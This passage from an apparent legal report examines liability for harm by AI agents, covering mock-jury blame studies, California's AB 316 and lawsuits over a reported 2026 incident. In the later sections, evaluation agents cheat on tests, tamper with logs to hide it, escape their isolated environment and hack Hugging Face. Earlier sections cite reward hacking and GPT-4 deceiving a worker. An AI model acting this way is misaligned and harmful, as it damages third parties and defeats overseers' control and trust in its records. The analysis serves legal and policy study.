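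Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 usable verdicts. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), because two verdicts had put all the fault on the AI and so left no proportions to preserve. The researchers counted leakage only if a share rose above its expected level by more than one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

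The 73% figure is easy to misread because it includes people like P099, who kept the balance between the three parties the same and explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". P099's answer counts as leakage only if the company should have answered for everything the AI did. Nguyen and colleagues use that assumption as an illustration without committing to it, and the case for it comes later, with the comparison between AI systems and employees. The 27% figure is better evidence of a problem, since these participants judged the victim or the user more harshly relative to the company than they had a few minutes earlier.

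The experiment also had no group that judged the same cases with only three parties from the beginning. Every participant started with a form that listed the AI, which a real jury never sees, so we can't tell whether the AI's presence changed the final verdicts. P033, for example, might have settled on 25, 30 and 45 without ever seeing the AI listed.

Leakage to the user is not always a mistake, either. Z Inc. is both developer and deployer, but in the deleted-data case Mr U gave the agent the password. In the bookkeeping example, the firm made that kind of decision. Some of the blame that moved to U may therefore have moved towards someone who had controlled what the agent could access.

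### When one percentage point decides everything

Small shifts in fault matter more in some American states than in others, because several rules have a threshold that abruptly changes what a party pays or receives. Under the strict American form of contributory negligence, a victim with even 1% of the fault recovers nothing, while the English rule described earlier only reduces the award. A milder version bars recovery once the victim has 50% of the fault. Joint and several liability helps the victim, because any defendant with some fault may have to pay the whole award, minus the victim's own share. Another version applies this only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

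Even P099's neutral approach can cost the victim the whole award in a state that bars recovery at 50% fault. Suppose damages are $100,000 and a juror assigns 45% of the fault to the victim and 15% to the AI. If the deployer absorbs the AI's share, the victim stays at 45% and can recover $55,000. If the juror instead scales everyone else up in proportion, the victim rises to 53% and gets nothing, even though the proportional measure would show no leakage.

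Jurors who know about a threshold might adjust their findings to get around it. In the third phase, participants learned two rules and saw a calculator that converted their percentages into dollars. Some learned one of the four threshold rules, while a control group learned only rules without thresholds. Few verdicts moved across the relevant threshold, 10 of 258 when the participant knew about it and 3 of 131 when the participant did not. Nguyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for any of the four rules tested separately. Together, the four rules raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

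The few people whose answers crossed the threshold did not mention the money. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that Z Inc. had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story.

The experiment tested some rules much better than others. Participants had a reason to change their verdict only if their earlier one fell just on the wrong side of the rule's threshold. For joint and several liability, 88% of verdicts were in the range the researchers wanted, but for contributory negligence only 23% were. Verdicts in real trials also suggest that thresholds have some influence. Eli Best and John Donohue found in 2012 that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim in states where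 doing so would bar the claim. Those states may differ in other ways, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, so the pattern does not prove that jurors were protecting victims.

### Why studies of self-driving cars disagree

The best-known experiments on blaming machines are about cars. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) describes five studies in which a car with two "drivers" kills a pedestrian. One driver steers and the other is supposed to step in if something goes wrong. Either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

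When only one driver made a mistake, blame did not reliably differ between humans and machines. A backup driver that wrongly swerved into the pedestrian scored 87 if human and 84 if a machine, according to an earlier draft, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018). But when both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, people blamed the machine less. In the first two studies, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine. The difference came from lower ratings for machines that shared the driving with a human. A machine driving alone scored about 76 for failing to swerve, but only 60 with a human backup and 49 as the backup to a human.

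Awad and Levine conclude that American juries may let carmakers off too easily when the driver also made a mistake, and that national safety rules might have to compensate. This conclusion depends on the size of the effect, which their later studies suggest may be small. When they presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article, the human scored 11 points higher than the machine. When they showed this kind of article to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, which would not decide many cases. The difference was still statistically reliable, and it was in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups.

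Franklin, Awad and Lagnado seem to have found the opposite in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021). They gave 198 people six stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash, and then gave 317 people five such stories. Some participants read about a human driver and others about an automated car making the same mistake. People blamed the automated car more overall, and also blamed it more in novel situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle, which tend to be easier for people than for machines.

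Both kinds of driver received less blame in harder situations. In the larger study, average blame was about 73 points per story for a simple situation, 61 for a novel one and 47 for a complex one. Participants made no more allowance for difficulty when the driver was a machine, even though they expected the machine to fail slightly more than the human. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard before letting them drive.

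The findings conflict mostly because the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues replaced the human driver with a machine, so participants had no human driver to blame. Awad and Levine found that people blame the machine less when a human sharing control of the car has also made a mistake. A person could consistently expect more of an automated car than of a human driver and still feel that the human who was meant to be watching the road should have intervened.

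The 2018 draft by Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine that were each driving alone and failed to swerve, and the two scored almost the same, at 75.7 and 75.6. The comparison used only one story, in which the mistake was easy to avoid. The larger study by Franklin and colleagues also found no clear difference between human and machine in simple situations, but their smaller study did find one.

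A later paper, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, suggests that people can't be relied on to recognise a moral crumple zone. According to the Path Model, someone who could not have prevented a crash should receive less blame. But people who have never supervised a self-driving car may not realise how hard it is to take over in time.

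A carmaker therefore gains little by blaming the car when nobody else made a mistake, but it may gain something by blaming a driver who was also at fault. Tesla did roughly this when it emphasised that its customer had accepted responsibility for the crash in Key Largo.

### A company with a machine and a company without one

None of the car studies directly tests whether people treat a company more leniently when a machine causes harm than when an employee does the same thing. A company considering the autonomy defence would want to know this. Awad and Levine asked some participants to rate the car and others to rate its manufacturer, but then combined the answers.

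In 2017, after its main domestic competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, saying the system had reacted to higher demand. The public remained angry, and the president of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". A 2021 draft of *Hiding Behind Machines*, by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, recounts the episode and examines whether that is true.

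Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) ran an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to rely on their own answers or delegate the task. About half could delegate to another person, and the rest to an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The result decided whether a third participant received extra money. That participant could then add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or deduct up to €4 from it.

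On average, people gave a reward even for failure. Someone whose own wrong answer had cost another person money received €0.85, while someone who had relied on an algorithm that got it wrong received €1.30. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). In the group where people could rely on a human instead of an algorithm, the figures were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

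Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine protects people from punishment better than delegating to another person, but their evidence is thin. Their significant result compares people who used a machine with people who did the work alone, and they do not report a direct test between people who used a machine and people who used a human. Those two groups differed by 47 cents after a failure, but individual rewards varied so widely that the gap could well be due to chance. When things went well, people who delegated to the machine also received 32 cents more than those who did the work themselves, so participants may simply have liked the decision to use it. Feier and colleagues themselves say that others would have to replicate the result in different settings.

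According to a summary by Feier and colleagues, Bigman and colleagues argued in 2020 that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates by age, race or gender than when a human does. This might benefit an employer accused of discrimination, since anger presumably affects how much people want to punish. But someone can be less angry at a company because its software has no prejudices and still think the company should compensate the applicants it rejected. In a 2018 experiment by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti, described by Nguyen and colleagues, participants read stories based on real AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, participants saw more wrongdoing by the AI but no more by the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

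The main studies therefore answer different questions, and only some of their answers would help a company.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues | A machine driving alone and a human driving alone | The machine got more blame overall |
| Awad and Levine | A machine sharing control with a human and a machine in full control | The machine got less blame if a human had also failed |
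| Feier and colleagues | A person who used a machine and a person who did the work | The person who used the machine got milder treatment after a failure |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Fault before and after the AI became unavailable as a culprit | Some of the AI's share went to victims and users |

### What a real jury would add

Nearly all these people judged alone, at a screen, from a paragraph or two of agreed facts, whereas a jury has to decide which witnesses to believe. In a case about an AI agent, lawyers would spend days arguing over what the agent did and whether the company could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues gave their participants the answers to such questions in one-line descriptions. None of the experiments tested the autonomy defence as a lawyer would present it, with an expert to explain that nobody could have predicted what the system did, and none included an opposing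 lawyer to ask why the company had given the system a password.

Enough jurors also have to agree with one another to reach a verdict. A participant who puts 65% of the fault on an AI system might change her mind after an hour with eleven people who disagree, or she might persuade them. Averages of private opinions can't show which is more likely.

The samples are another problem. Online participants are used to surveys, and excluding everyone without a degree, as Nguyen and colleagues did, makes participants less like jurors. Of the 312 people who opened their survey, 94 gave up, and the researchers encouraged those who struggled with the screening questions to quit. Awad and Levine's national sample is much better, and it produced their smallest effect.

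Hypothetical cases may also produce less emotional judgments than real ones. Awad and Levine note that research on this is mixed. People often mispredict their own behaviour, but their judgments of other people may be more reliable. Real crashes come with photographs, grieving relatives and newspaper commentary, and vivid details affect judgment.

Research on actual jurors is less favorable to companies than some of the experiments are. In a 2000 book, Valerie Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. She did not find that they made defendants pay just because they were rich, and they were rather suspicious of the people suing, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Jurors in an AI case could hold both attitudes, for example by expecting more of the developer while also wondering why the victim had kept no backup.

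People also separate blame from payment. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. Similarly, the jury in the Tesla case put most of the fault on the driver but still ordered the company to pay a very large sum. An experiment that measured only the percentages of fault would have made that jury look lenient towards the company.

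### Whether delegation makes people less honest

If people do go easier on those who use machines, someone planning to behave badly has a reason to use one. But the participants in Germany were not significantly more likely to delegate to an algorithm (56%) than to a person (46%). Their choice depended on how badly they thought they had done on the puzzles.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, reports 13 experiments on the temptation to cheat through a machine. In most of them, participants see a series of die rolls, report each number and earn one cent for each point reported, so they can earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. The experiments measure what people do when a machine can act for them, but not whether others would blame them less for it.

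When participants reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine, such as what to report after rolling a two, about 75% were. When they chose which of three sets of examples to train it on, about half chose the honest set. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment in which participants were free to report for themselves.

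The dial may make dishonesty look slightly more common than it was, because any setting short of complete accuracy counted as cheating, and some people who chose the middle may have seen it as a reasonable compromise. But the results were similar when the dial had different labels and when honesty was measured more finely. The most likely explanation is that people avoid thinking of themselves as cheats. This is easier when they ask a machine to pursue profit and leave the dishonest part to it than when they tell it to report a two as a six, which is plainly cheating.

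A vague request to a human employee can have the same effect, so it matters whether machines are worse. Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for no more cheating from an AI than from a person in the die game. In a second game, about paying tax on earnings, the difference was small: they wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Humans and AI models differed more in how often they complied. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%.

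The models in these tests, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The dial experiment used a simple algorithm, so its finding doesn't depend on these models. It is also the most relevant result to the autonomy defence. A manager who tells an agent to cut costs and never asks how can later say, perhaps truthfully, that she did not tell it to break any rules. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. Whether that ignorance would help the manager in court depends on what the law expected her to foresee.

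## Foreseeability and intent when an AI system acts unexpectedly

In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios, the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. He had not asked it to hack anything. If the gym sued him, "the AI did it" would be too vague to help, and his lawyer would have to turn it into a recognised legal argument, such as that the agent's act broke the chain of causation, that he could not have foreseen the harm, or that he lacked the intent the law requires.

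### What each argument has to show

To argue causation, the man would accept that he set things going, and perhaps that he was careless, but claim that the agent's later act was so independent and extraordinary that it alone should count as the cause. An intervening act is not enough by itself. In 1948 an English court held a decorator liable after he left a customer's front door unlocked and a thief walked in and took the jewellery. The thief acted freely, but theft was the reason to lock the door. An intervening act generally does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The man in Australia would struggle to make this argument, because a full class has room for a newcomer only if somebody else loses a place.

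The foreseeability argument concerns what a reasonable person could have expected beforehand. In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that harm of this general kind was a real prospect, and the defendant tries to rebut this with evidence of what people knew at the time from tests, research and earlier incidents. Since the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable, showing that nobody predicted the route the agent took does not help the defendant much. This argument overlaps with the first, because a foreseeable act by the agent will rarely break the chain of causation.

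The intent argument can succeed even if the harm was entirely predictable. It matters only where the law requires a particular state of mind, as it does for most serious crimes and some civil claims. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI defences, gives defamation, fraud and discrimination as examples. In such cases, the prosecutor or claimant must prove that some human had the required state of mind. Negligence does not require this proof, so the same man could owe the gym damages for negligence without being guilty of hacking it.

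A court would treat the philosophers' argument that nobody controls a learning machine as evidence for one of these, not as a separate item.

### What California's AB 316 says

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bans the autonomy defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In the bookkeeping example, the ban covers the developer, the firm, the employee who typed the instruction, and any company that adapted the model. The Assembly committee read the definition of AI as broad enough to include search engines and social media algorithms.

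The statute then says that a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The wording is a little clumsy, because in an affirmative defence the defendant proves extra facts that defeat the claim, such as that the victim knowingly accepted the risk, whereas causation and foreseeability are things the plaintiff has to prove. But it is clear enough that defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability.

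These exceptions were missing from the version legislators debated in the spring of 2025. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the bill's purpose but feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about an AI system. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), they wrote that such evidence might bear on "causation, foreseeability of harm, and the comparative fault of other parties". The final text protects evidence on the same three subjects, in the same order. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, told the governor in its *Request for Signature* (2025) that Senate amendments had removed the opposition and that the Legislature had passed the bill unanimously.

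The sponsors made a large concession to win that vote. An earlier analysis by the Assembly's Judiciary Committee had described the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably. The law that passed expressly allows that argument, the most useful of the three in a negligence case.

Supporters of AB 316 mainly argued that whoever profits from AI should be liable for the harm it does, and that victims should not have to wait for courts to settle the question. The Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability law as a corner shop. It also expected fewer motions and appeals, since defendants would have one less issue to contest. It compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. California law is tougher on dog owners than this suggests,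 because it makes them pay for most bites even if they were careful, whereas AB 316 does not impose that kind of liability for AI.

Opponents thought the bill would discourage investment. TechNet warned that it risked imposing strict liability, since a company that could not explain its system's behavior might have no defense left. The exceptions largely address this concern. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that the bill ruled out a defense before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. That objection is still partly valid, because the statute leaves open whether the developer, the deployer or the user should be liable.

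### Does AB 316 change who wins?

It probably will not do so often. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "a theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have tried in California and that was unlikely to work. The only attempt either committee cited was Air Canada's, and the Senate's analysis repeated the common mistake of attributing the words "separate legal entity" to the airline. Even a group that supported the bill wrote that it would not make plaintiffs' cases easier to prove.

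Suppose the restaurant sued the developer of the bookkeeping agent in California. The developer's lawyer could not tell the jury that the developer owes nothing because the agent deleted the records by itself. But the statute restricts the conclusions she can argue for more than the evidence she can use, so she could still call an expert to testify that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. If the jury believed the expert, the developer would win, as it would have before 2026.

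AB 316 may have more effect on the causation argument. The claim that the agent's act broke the chain of causation is almost exactly what the statute forbids, yet the statute also protects evidence about causation. A judge could reconcile the two by letting defendants show that their own conduct made no difference. The developer could prove, for instance, that a human intruder had deleted the records, or that a fire would have destroyed them that night anyway. It could not argue that the agent's independence frees it from liability. On this reading, AB 316 abolishes only the weakest of the three arguments.

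The exception for comparative fault could even hurt some victims. An AI system is presumably not a "person or entity" under the statute, so a California jury would divide fault only among people and organisations. AB 316 removes the AI as a culprit, but a defendant can still blame the victim or the user, and nothing in the statute prevents the blame leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found among their mock jurors.

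California's Civil Code now rules out the argument that a company owes nothing because its AI acted alone. No court seems to have published a ruling that applies the section in its first eleven months. It may matter more in disputes that never reach a court, because a customer who receives a letter making that argument can reply by quoting one sentence of the Code. The section covers only civil cases, so it doesn't affect whether a prosecutor can prove intent.

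### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack is the best available test of these arguments, because the agents did something far outside their task and harmed a company that had no part in it. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It launched about 10,000 agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that roughly 1,200 agents joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

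OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to Semafor's summary of OpenAI's first account, the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the evaluation's answer sheets. METR's findings suggest that the attack was part of a larger effort. Painter testified that the agents had developed ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. He called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that effort.

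California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, without proper oversight and deliberately without the safeguards it puts in its public products. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

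No court has tested these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the Associated Press quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had already filed a separate suit against OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, alleging that the attack violated the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computer systems without permission, and is not asking for money. Liu notes that OpenAI called this suit "completely without merit" while acknowledging that the breach was serious.

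Neither case is a straightforward claim for compensation. California relies on its unfair competition law, which covers misleading and unlawful business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers the public. It wants OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents attacked, is not the plaintiff in either case, so even a complete victory for California would not settle what OpenAI owes it.

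### Was the attack foreseeable?

OpenAI needed to foresee only the general kind of harm, not a message board with 1,200 members, so whether the harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how one describes it. A narrow enough description makes every accident unforeseeable, while one as broad as "an AI system might do damage" makes everything foreseeable, and the requirement then no longer protects anyone from liability.

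A sensible middle course is to ask whether someone could have described the risk beforehand in enough detail to suggest a precaution. OpenAI plainly could have in this case. It was testing agents for their ability to attack computers, and it put them in an isolated environment. The main reason to isolate such a test is that the agents might otherwise attack something real, so it would be odd for OpenAI to claim that it could not have foreseen such an attack. OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have anticipated how the isolation failed, since its agents found a vulnerability that nobody knew about. But that argument is about whether its precautions were good enough, not whether the risk was foreseeable.

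The agents' departure from their instructions was predictable in general terms too. In May 2025, fourteen months before the attack, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection collected several examples in its analysis of AB 316. In one, from years earlier, a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. In another, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision and got a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The committee also warned that some AI systems had shown a rudimentary ability to evade human oversight. Legislative staff found this in published sources, and a company that builds AI systems could have done the same.

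Nobody had instructed the boat to drive in circles, but anyone who knows how such systems learn can predict that one of them will pursue a high score in a way its designers dislike. The same is true of an agent that cheats on an evaluation. Its designers can expect it to look for a shortcut even if they don't know which one it will find, or when. "We never told it to do that" is therefore a poor answer to a negligence claim, because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant ordered the harm.

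California's strongest allegation about foreseeability is that OpenAI had warning signs. If OpenAI had evidence in June that agents were getting out, the July attack was foreseeable in a much more concrete way than any boat race example could show. California also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but this number is less useful because the complaint's introduction does not say how many of these incidents happened before July. Later incidents can't show what OpenAI should have expected when it started the test, although they are relevant to whether a court should order it to change its practices.

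OpenAI's public reply does not help it much. If every major lab has identified the problem, a court may ask why OpenAI did not plan for it. The company might answer that the labs identified it only afterwards, or that knowing about misbehaviour in general did not mean anyone expected hundreds of agents to coordinate. The word "unprecedented" may well be accurate in that sense. But a company that runs a larger and riskier test than any before it should expect that things could go wrong in ways past experience does not show.

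Hindsight could mislead jurors in such a case. They will hear about the escape before they hear what OpenAI knew, and people who know how something ended tend to overrate how predictable it was. Some AI behaviour does surprise everyone. In 2025 researchers discovered that one model can pass bad habits to another through training data in which humans could see nothing wrong, a finding the Children's Advocacy Institute cited in its letter to the governor. A developer caught out by this in 2023 would have had a good argument that the harm was unforeseeable, but that argument would be much weaker today because the finding is public and developers can test for it. The defence therefore gets weaker with every published incident, and it most helps the developer who has the first accident of its kind.

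### The view that agents are only tools

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, thinks companies use humanlike language about AI agents to escape responsibility. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he compared agents to tools. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*).

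This describes many agents well, including one that sends spam because its user asked for spam. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had told its agents to carry out attacks inside a test, but the agents chose the target. If they had been following instructions, OpenAI would have ordered a crime, but Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, writes that no human at OpenAI or any other frontier company directed or even suggested that agents hack outside victims. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes a rogue agent as one that may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods "that exceed its authorized scope". An agent that spends days concealing how it completed a task is not doing what its operator told it to do.

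Ferguson's conclusion is still mostly right, because it doesn't depend on the instructions. A building contractor whose crane drops its load is responsible for how he chose, maintained and used the crane, even if nobody instructed it to let go. Companies should be responsible in the same way for agents that go beyond their instructions, and calling an agent a tool is a fair reminder of that. But the comparison is misleading if it suggests that a company needs to check only the instructions it gave, because an agent, unlike a crane, may look for ways around its restrictions.

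The FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to reports that Zweifel-Keegan cites. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. The agency enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and can prove deception without proving that a company intended it, so it is better placed than a prosecutor to deal with an attack that no human intended.

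Ferguson has not always favoured using these powers against AI companies. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews, because he thought it wrong to punish a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose product. The two positions are compatible because any fake review would have involved a dishonest customer misusing Rytr's tool, whereas no outsider had misused OpenAI's agents.

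He also argued that "audit trails tell the real story", meaning records of who authorised a task and what limits applied. Investigators can often use such records to establish what happened, and a company that keeps good ones will find it easier to defend itself. But Painter testified that the agents in the July attack had tried to tamper with logs, and records are reliable evidence only if the agent cannot change them.

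### Why hacking law fits poorly

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors would probably charge them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the attack, the result "would read like a criminal indictment".

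A company commits a crime through its people, whose knowledge and intentions the law can treat as the company's own. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, she would have known what she was doing, which would have supplied the state of mind that is the only element missing when an AI agent does it. An agent has no state of mind that the CFAA recognises, and the people at OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in while it was going on.

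The CFAA requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised. Johnson cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time, why the access was unauthorised. Such knowledge will be very hard to prove if OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current statute to bring a charge.

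Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees in part. He told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know what its agents could do. After the second, third or fourth, he thinks, another attack is at least "knowing". This is a good argument about foreseeability but a weaker one about intent, because a company may know that its agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular agent is inside a particular computer. Going ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk is recklessness, and the CFAA does not generally punish reckless access. Its offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who first gained access intentionally.

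American criminal law offers one way around this problem, because it can treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes, and which of the two it did could matter a great deal. An engineer who missed an alert was at most careless, but a manager who saw it and told everyone to stop looking might come close to the legal standard for knowledge. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI did this.

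LASST may face the same difficulty under state law, because most offences in California's computer-access statute require that the defendant acted knowingly. It may also have to explain why it, rather than Hugging Face, is entitled to sue.

The best-known dispute about AI agents and the CFAA concerns a different element, authorisation. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop through a customer's Amazon account. The customer had given the agent permission but Amazon had not, and the parties disagree about whose permission counts. The case went up to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Perplexity built Comet to visit shops, and the agent went where its user sent it. A rule about whose permission counts would not help much with the Hugging Face attack, since neither the owner of the computers nor anyone at OpenAI had given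 permission.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, "and yet no ...", according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. This is convincing for criminal law. It is also right for civil law if everyone involved took reasonable care and no stricter rule applies. But a careless developer could be liable under current law. Ohm told the senators that state tort law and the FTC's powers could both provide a basis for accountability. He still wanted new legislation, including strict liability for AI developers when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, because he expected the courts to produce years of confusing decisions.

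### What the Hawley–Murphy bill would change

The day after the hearing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hawley had told the subcommittee that an agent is a product, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

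The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes a US senator's bill on AI agent liability in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

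For developers, this would more or less replace intent with foreseeability. A prosecutor would no longer have to show that anyone at the company knew about a particular break-in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, since it was measuring how well they hacked. The trial would then be about whether the isolated environment was a reasonable safeguard, which is roughly what a jury would decide in a negligence case.

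The rule for operators is harder to assess. If operators are liable only when they know that damage is coming, the bill adds little to present law, because few will know. Roll Call describes the provision more broadly, as making users liable for "reckless deployment". That would cover someone who realised that an agent might well break into a system and ran it anyway. The man who wanted a place in the fitness class would probably not be liable under either version, unless he had reason to think that his agent hacked into systems.

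"Should have known" is a fair standard for making a company pay but a low one for sending someone to prison, since ordinary carelessness is not usually a crime. Murphy has said that executives could face jail, but the wrong person could be convicted. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company, and an engineer who configured a test would be easier to prosecute than the executives who set its schedule. The bill would be fairer if it required recklessness for a criminal conviction and kept the lower standard for civil claims.

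Bailey doubts that changing the CFAA would help, because Congress meant such laws to be neutral between technologies. The bill is not neutral, since it would hold the developer of an AI agent to a stricter standard than someone who wrote an ordinary program that spread out of control. That could be justified if agents are much more likely to get into other people's computers on their own, and the events of July suggest that they are.

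The White House prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. There is no sign so far of a committee vote on Hawley's bill. Even if Congress passed it, prosecutors could not use its criminal provisions against OpenAI for the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under criminal laws passed after they acted.

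## Treating the system as an employee or a legal person

The proposals to change hacking law, like most of the rules before them, treat an AI agent as a thing that people build, configure and supervise. Some lawyers would go further and treat it as an actor, either an employee or a legal person like a company. If the bookkeeping agent resembles an employee, the firm is liable for its mistakes. If it becomes a legal person, it could be liable itself, and the restaurant would have to collect from the software.

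### How an employer comes to pay for a clerk

Suppose a clerk had deleted the restaurant's records by hand. The restaurant could hold the firm vicariously liable, but it would have to prove that the clerk did something wrong, usually that she was negligent. A mistake alone would not be enough, since even a careful clerk can be misled by a mislabeled folder.

She must also have been an employee, not an independent contractor such as a plumber, whose customers aren't normally liable for his carelessness. The American test is whether the firm had the right to control how she did her work. Cheng-chi Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, stresses that the right is enough, even if the employer hardly ever uses it.

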